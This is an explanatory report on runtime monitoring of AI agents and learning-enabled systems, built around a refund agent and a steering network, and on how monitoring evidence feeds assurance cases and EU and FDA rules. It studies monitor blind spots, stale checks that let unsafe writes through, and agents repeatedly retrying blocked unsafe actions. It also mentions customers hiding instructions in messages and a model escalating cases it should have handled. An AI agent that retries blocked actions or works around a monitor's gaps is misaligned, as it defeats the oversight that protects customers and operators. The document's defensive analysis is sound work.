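More specific rules reduced the interruptions. One rule flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient had not appeared in the customer's earlier account data. In GPT-4o's banking runs, this rule had a lower false-alarm rate than flagging every transfer (24% versus 44%), but it also lowered the detection rate from 79% to 70%. Across 700 harmless banking runs by various models, the rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

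A monitor that checks only the type and order of actions can't detect some kinds of harm, however specific its rules are. On R-Judge, another collection of agent records, the general rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe cases and 16.3% of safe ones. Most of the unsafe cases involved the content of a message, such as bad advice or private information, which this kind of monitor doesn't check.

The shop can avoid the problem with AgentDojo's logs by recording every approval with its order number, amount and time. Customer-service conversations are well suited to this, since the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs. Recording the time also lets a rule require a recent approval. In a demonstration on logs that the researchers wrote themselves, MonPoly checked a rule with a 24-hour limit. It allowed a data export 12 hours after the user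 had consented and flagged the same export after 48 hours.

### Changes between the check and the payment

A monitor's verdict can be correct when it is made but out of date by the time the payment goes through. For example, a clerk might withdraw the approval for order 23 just after the monitor has checked it. Zheng, Long and colleagues (*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, 2026) tested this kind of problem on a real database with 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting somebody access. They changed the data between the check and the write. Some changes made the operation unsafe, and others, such as a new audit number, were harmless.

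| When the system writes | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| After an earlier, separate check | 45.5% | 0% |
| Only if nothing in the database has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Only if this record has not changed | 0% | 80% |
| Only if the safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

The 45.5% reflects the forced timing. When changes occurred at random moments, a separate check led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. That rate may be acceptable for a note on an order but perhaps not for large payments.

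The shop should therefore include the approval check in the payment instruction itself, so that 650 is paid for order 23 only if a valid approval for that order exists at that moment. This protects only against hazards covered by the conditions that engineers include. All five hazards that Zheng and colleagues had left out of the conditions got through. The check is also harder to implement if approvals and payments are in separate systems, because one database instruction can't cover both.

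### Recovery after a block or a mistake

After the monitor blocks a refund, the customer is still waiting. The agent can also discover a mistake after it has paid. It has several ways to recover:

| Recovery | What the refund agent does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Sends the same refund again after a timeout | The first attempt may have worked |
| Replan | Asks a clerk to approve order 23 | The agent may not find a compliant route |
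| Undo | Cancels a refund that is still pending | Works only until the bank has paid |
| Compensating action | Asks the customer to return an overpayment | The customer may refuse |
| Escalate | Hands the conversation to a clerk | Takes staff time |

Retrying makes sense after a temporary fault, such as a lost connection. Each payment request needs a unique number, called an idempotency key, so that the payment system ignores a second copy and doesn't pay the customer twice.

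Retrying after a block seldom helps. In the study by Sah and colleagues, only one of the 28 runs with three rejections in a row succeeded. The verifier gave the same reason each time, so more attempts would probably not have helped.

The message that comes with a block strongly affects whether the agent tries the action again. Zheng and colleagues blocked four small open-weight models in 1,839 cases where any repeat of the action would have been unsafe. When the message reported only that the record had changed, and the model saw a possibly outdated copy, it tried again in 48.2% of cases. Showing the current data reduced this to 26.6%, and adding that a safety condition had failed reduced it to 5.2%. When the message named the condition and its current value, the rate was 1.6%. The refund monitor should therefore return "order 23 has no approval" instead of "refund failed". The experiment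 doesn't show whether the agents then finished their tasks.

The evidence for replanning is better. In the household test, warning the agent instead of stopping it at the same threshold led to more than four times as many completed tasks, but also to more unsafe runs. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues report that in simulation, four in five runs with a refused action still reached a compliant outcome.

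In Soteria's airline test, Gemini 3 Flash with a verified plan but no runtime monitor completed 31 of 50 tasks, 19 of them without a violation. With the monitor, it again completed 31, all without a violation, which suggests that the agent usually found another way to complete the task when the monitor blocked it. He et al. credit the plan with guiding this recovery, but they did not test the monitor without a plan, so the message that came with each block may also have helped.

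The much lower recovery rates in the Verifier Tax study partly reflect weak agents. Runs with a rejection but no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, not far below the 21.3% for runs with neither. Runs with both a rejection and a technical error, such as a badly formed tool call, succeeded only 7.7% of the time.

These experiments mostly concern actions that the monitor stopped in time. For actions that have already happened, database engineers have long used sagas, in which every step has a matching step that reverses or offsets it. If the agent has restocked a returned kettle, paid the refund and emailed the customer, and then finds it used the wrong order, it works backwards by sending a corrected email, cancelling the refund or asking for the money back, and taking the kettle out of stock. The email and the payment can't be fully reversed, so it is safer to do them last. A monitor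 can also try each call on a copy of the shop's records first, as Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues do in their simulations, so that a blocked call never changes the real records.

If nothing else works, the agent can escalate. Escalating was right in the PayPal case, but Opus 4.6 also escalated 23 retail cases it should have handled itself. The staff time required depends on how often agents escalate. If the shop has 2,000 refund cases a day, 5% of them exceed 500, and a clerk needs three minutes for each, approvals take five hours of work a day. A monitor that also stopped 29.3% of the other 1,900 cases would add about 28 hours, and clerks with that many cases would be tempted to approve them without reading them.

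## From monitors and repairs to a case for trust

When a shop tests its refund agent, checks every tool call and corrects the policy text after each mistake, the resulting records don't show on their own that the agent is safe to use. An assurance case turns them into an argument, which starts from a claim about a stated use, such as "on domestic orders, the agent pays fewer than one wrong refund in 10,000 cases", and divides that claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. It also lists the assumptions behind the evidence, for example that the supplier hasn't changed the model since the test. When the main claim is about safety, engineers usually call the assurance case a safety case.

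Many teams draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence and context. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes such a case for SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system. The case covers a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, so it needs evidence about both the monitor and the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* calls for cases that show which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on, instead of a single verdict of "safe".

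### An argument in five steps

The general argument for relying on monitoring and repair goes like this:

1. Testing before release cannot cover all real use, so some dangerous errors remain.
2. Monitors detect these errors while the system runs.
3. Responses act in time to prevent harm.
4. Repairs remove the causes without adding new errors.
5. The system is therefore trustworthy for its stated use.

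The claim about testing is well supported, but it only explains why a system needs more than tests. The claims about monitors, responses and repairs are partly true. Monitors detect some errors, and responses prevent some of the harm. In the comparison of 16 repair methods, most repairs fixed a small share of the errors and caused regressions. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how large these shares are.

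The argument also lacks the premise that the remaining failures are rare and mild enough for the stated use. Someone has to set limits on the frequency and severity of failures before anyone can judge whether a monitor is good enough.

### How many dangerous errors remain

Suppose a steering network makes ten dangerous errors in 10,000 hours of driving, meaning errors that would cause a crash if nothing intervened. The monitor catches a share c of them, and the response works in a share r of the cases caught. The number that remains is

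10 × (1 − c × r)

With c at 60% and r at 90%, the safeguards prevent 54% of the crashes, and 4.6 remain. If the monitor fails on the same kinds of input as the network and catches only 20%, then 8.2 crashes remain.

| Errors the monitor catches | Cases in which the response works | Crashes that remain in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 4.6 |
| 60% | 100% | 4.0 |
| 80% | 90% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 90% | 8.2 |

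If the limit for this use is five crashes in 10,000 hours, the system passes with the first monitor and fails badly with the last. A perfect response would prevent only another 0.6 crashes, because four of the ten errors never trigger a response. The 90% must also be measured on alarms that come too late. A team that tests its backup controller only on timely alarms will overestimate r.

The formula leaves out harm that the safeguards themselves cause. If the car also brakes for no reason once an hour, and one in 5,000 of these false interventions causes a crash, that adds two crashes in 10,000 hours. The total is then 6.6 crashes with the better monitor. With the monitor that catches 20%, it is 10.2, slightly more than with no monitor.

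### Common blind spots

A monitor's catch rate depends on which errors the model makes, as the conflicting results for ensembles suggest.

The drop from 60% to 20% can happen without any change in the monitor. For example, the monitor might catch 70% of the network's errors in bad weather, where the images look unfamiliar, but only 10% on ordinary-looking roads, where the network is wrong because its training data were wrong.

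| | Errors in bad weather | Errors on ordinary-looking roads | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | 50 | 10 | 35 + 1 = 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Real use | 10 | 50 | 7 + 5 = 12 of 60 (20%) |

The team measured 60% correctly, but on the wrong mix of errors. Engineers can easily produce such a mix by accident, because adding fog to a test image is far easier than finding a mistake that nobody noticed in the training data.

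For this purpose, the monitor is independent of the model if inputs that mislead the model are no harder than others for the monitor. It can lose this independence if the two learn from the same images, as SelfOracle and its steering network do, or rely on the same camera. The same person may also have written the training instructions and the monitor's rules, and forgotten the same case in both.

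Independence matters just as much when a team adds a second monitor. If two monitors each catch 60% of the errors independently, both miss an error in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases, so together they catch 84% and 2.4 crashes remain. If they catch exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and 4.6 crashes remain.

A team can't assume independence by default, because a missed error raises no alarm and counterexamples could go unnoticed. It has to find the model's dangerous errors from another source, such as crash records or a labelled sample of drives, and count how many the monitor caught. At ten errors in 10,000 hours, collecting 50 takes 50,000 hours. If the monitor caught 30 of them, its true catch rate could be from 45% to 74%. That leaves between 3.4 and 5.9 crashes, so even this much driving would not settle whether the system meets a limit of five.

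Using a different sensor, different training data or a different team makes shared blind spots less likely. This is a good reason to expect some independence, but it doesn't provide a value to use in the calculation.

### What a repair does to earlier evidence

Repairs can also make the monitor less useful. The monitor catches six of the ten errors and misses four. Suppose the team retrains the network on images from the alarms and removes five of the six errors that the monitor could catch. The network now makes half as many dangerous errors, but the number of crashes falls by less than half, from 4.6 to somewhere above 2.3, because the monitor misses four of the five errors that remain.

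But the monitor still misses the other four errors, and the response to the fifth fails a tenth of the time, so 4.1 crashes remain on average. The monitor's catch rate has fallen from 60% to 20% because the repair removed the errors it was good at finding. To avoid this, the team needs repair data from labelled samples and incident reports as well as alarms.

Each update therefore raises the question of which evidence still holds. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* distinguishes updates that keep the component's contract with the rest of the system, and may need only local checks, from updates that change this contract and may invalidate several claims that depend on it. For a retrained steering network, the evidence could divide as follows:

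| Evidence from before the repair | What the team has to do |
|---|---|
| Tests of the network alone and in the simulator | Rerun them, including the conditions the repair wasn't meant to affect |
| Robustness and fairness tests | Rerun them, since a repair can make either worse |
| Count of failure-free runs | Start again |
| Monitor that reads the network's internal values | Rebuild its reference data, then measure its catch and false-alarm rates again |
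| Monitor that sees only the camera images | Keep its threshold, but measure its catch rate on the new network's errors |
| Proof that the backup can stop the car | Keep it if the brakes, sensors and timing are the same, since it doesn't depend on the network |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a pattern for systems that keep changing, in which the team compares each version with the previous one. The team supports the comparison with regression tests, safety indicators, incident trends and records of who approved the release. Each piece of evidence has a timestamp and a link to earlier versions.

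Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. If an update can raise the error rate by 5% without failing the comparison, ten such updates can raise it by 63%. The team should therefore also compare each version with a fixed baseline.

### Updating the case from monitoring data

A dynamic assurance case changes while the system is in use. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes frameworks in which new evidence strengthens or weakens individual claims. For the car, a claim might be that the network keeps the car in its lane in light rain, and the evidence might be how often the car comes within 25 centimetres of the line. If the evidence weakens the claim too much, the team can remove light rain from the car's stated conditions of use until it has repaired the network.

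Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, put numbers on such claims. Subjective logic splits the judgement of a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In its standard form, after g periods without a violation and v periods with one,

belief = g/(g + v + 2)

disbelief = v/(g + v + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(g + v + 2)

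| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 98 clean hours | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 98 clean hours, then one violation | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The violation barely changes the belief, although it could be the first sign that the latest update broke something. Herd and Heinemann therefore use a different rule, which raises confidence while there are no violations and lowers it promptly when one occurs. They accept that the result is no longer an exact statistical estimate. It is more useful for deciding when to act than for calculating how many crashes remain. They demonstrated the method in simulation on a driving function that detects construction cones.

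Most runtime monitors don't provide a failure probability. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that they typically report only whether the system violated a constraint, and usually can't account for how common each context is. The context itself may also be uncertain, since a monitor can't always determine whether a drizzle counts as rain.

Blind spots cause a more serious problem for dynamic cases. In 10,000 hours, the monitor that catches 60% of the ten errors raises six correct alarms, and the one that catches 20% raises two. If the team counts only alarms, the system with the worse monitor looks three times as safe. A rule that raises confidence when alarms are rare would reward the team for a monitor that misses most errors. The case needs at least one source of evidence that doesn't pass through the monitor, such as clerks who check a random sample of refunds.

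### Whether monitoring can make up for less testing

Engineers disagree about whether a team with good runtime safeguards may release a model after less testing. Those in favour can point out that some failures appear only in real use, so the last months of testing may find little. Delay also does harm if the system would prevent accidents or help patients. And with a verified backup, the system's safety depends much less on how well the team tested the model.

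However, an imperfect monitor can make up for only a little skipped testing. Suppose thorough testing would reduce the network's dangerous errors to ten in 10,000 hours, but a team skips it and releases a network that makes 30. Safeguards that prevent 54% of crashes would still leave 13.8, more than the ten that the better network would cause with no safeguards. The less tested network causes no more crashes than that only if it makes at most 10/0.46, or about 22, dangerous errors. With the monitor that catches 20%, the limit is about 12.

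If a team tests the model less, it also knows less about what the monitor misses, because it measures the monitor's catch rate on known model errors.

Medical devices offer some evidence, though it doesn't settle the dispute. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025, only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to a study reported by HealthDay (2026). Only 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises an earlier study that found 182 recall events involving 60 of 950 authorised devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors.

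Early recalls suggest that more testing before release would have found some of the faults, but they also show that somebody found the faults after release. Neither study compares similar devices that received different amounts of testing, which is the central issue in the dispute.

How much a team can reduce testing before release should depend on the safeguard. For the refund agent, a program that blocks every unapproved payment above 500 works the same way whatever the model proposes, so the shop can reasonably test less for that one hazard. It still has to test for rude replies, wrong refusals and small overpayments, which the block doesn't affect. An error predictor is a much weaker reason to release early because its catch rate depends on the model.

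EU law takes a similar position on one narrow question. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans certain AI systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Runtime guardrails can count as safeguards, but the recitals require safeguards to demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

### Requirements that nobody wrote

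Another objection is that monitors cover only requirements that somebody thought to write. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call the difference between what people intend and what they specify a semantic gap. They attribute it to complex systems, unpredictable surroundings and tasks that used to rely on human intuition or ethical judgement. The gap reduces confidence that statements in an assurance case reflect the system's actual safety. *Beyond Component Testing* adds that agents often have goals that depend on the situation and that people can specify only in part, such as "escalate appropriately".

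The objection also affects the calculation, because the ten dangerous errors include only kinds that somebody knew to count. If nobody thought of flooded underpasses, errors there are missing from both the ten and the monitor's rules, and the true number of remaining crashes is higher than 4.6.

Error predictors partly answer this objection because they need no written requirement. Another partial answer is to write requirements about outcomes instead of causes. "Always be able to stop within the clear road ahead" covers a fallen tree, a cow and a lorry without naming any of them. It would cover the flood too, but only if the sensors registered the water as an obstacle. For an agent, a daily cap on total refunds similarly limits the loss from a trick that nobody foresaw.

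Neither reply removes the objection, so a team needs a way to learn about harm that none of its monitors is designed to detect, usually through complaints, incident reports and people who review ordinary cases. When the team finds a new kind of harm, it should write a new rule and also add a new claim to the assurance case.

### Who monitors, and with which logs

These arguments assume that an organisation can collect the evidence. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) investigated the obstacles in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as NIST AI 800-4 in March 2026. Their team held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for outside experts and a larger one for NIST's AI consortium. The report puts total attendance at over 250, but its figures for the three workshops add up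 to 216. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team also reviewed 87 papers and sorted excerpts from them in the same way.

It divides monitoring into six categories. The examples below apply them to the refund agent.

| Category | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of wrong refunds in a checked sample |
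| Operational | Whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent and of high quality for people | Whether customers understand a refusal |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Customers who hide instructions in a message |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and guidelines | Whether logs contain data the shop may not keep |
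| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether one group of customers gets more wrong refusals |

Most of the methods in earlier sections fall under functionality or security. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature. Rao and colleagues see this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the topic.

Fragmented logs are one of the main obstacles to making a case for trust. When a refund is wrong, the model's supplier may hold the record of the model's output, while the shop has the order record and a payment company has the transfer record. Unless these records are joined, nobody can measure how many wrong refunds the monitor caught. Privacy rules and contracts can stop the companies from sharing them, and engineers may need to limit what they log.

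Responsibility is often just as unclear. Workshop participants asked who should monitor, who has to fix an incident, and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" These questions affect the premise that responses act in time, because if the shop expects its supplier to watch for bad answers and the supplier expects the shop to, an alarm may reach nobody.

Participants also described a lack of trusted standards and of correct answers to compare outputs with. Monitoring costs money and needs skilled staff, and competition pushes companies to release quickly. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, since reports may expose them to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets. One participant warned that organisations without enough experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". An assurance case can make this worse if readers mistake a neat diagram for good evidence.

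The report lists obstacles that practitioners and researchers raised but does not measure how common each one is. The workshops took place more than a year and a half ago, so some of the tool gaps may have narrowed. Unclear responsibility and weak incentives are less likely to have gone away by themselves.

### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, a provider must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies with the Act's requirements. Where relevant, this includes analysing how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, and the provider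 must include a written monitoring plan in its technical documentation.

The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaces this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. It also postpones the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

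The monitoring duty in Article 72 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The article itself hasn't been postponed, but the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements that the monitoring has to check have been. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except those for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A provider may therefore hesitate to make a major repair that would bring an old system under the new rules.

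Medical devices are a better example for Article 72 than either of the running examples, because a refund agent is probably not high-risk and cars mostly come under separate vehicle rules. *Beyond Component Testing* notes that medical device manufacturers already have binding surveillance duties under the EU's medical device law, and the AI Act lets them build the new monitoring into their existing plans.

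### Approving updates in advance

In the United States, the FDA lets medical device manufacturers obtain approval for some model updates before making them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan describe the intended changes, their likely impact, and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them. The FDA reviews the plan with the device application, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each.

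Suppose a company sells a network that marks polyps in images of the gut. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new cameras if the new version detects at least as many polyps on a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms. But a version that also judged whether a polyp was cancerous would probably need a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

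With such a plan, the regulator judges the repair process instead of each repaired model. This makes sense only if the plan's tests can detect regressions. A manufacturer that reuses one test set for every update will gradually fit its model to that set, and the plan should prevent this.

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 72% of the plans, public information covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. For the rest, a hospital may not be able to find out how the device can change or how users will be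 told about a change. The researchers could not identify why manufacturers don't use the plans more.

The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, including after release, has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency aims to finish it in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, and to draft guidance on generative AI. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before release and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Change-control plans fit these devices poorly when the manufacturer builds on another company's language model, because the manufacturer can't list the supplier's changes in advance.
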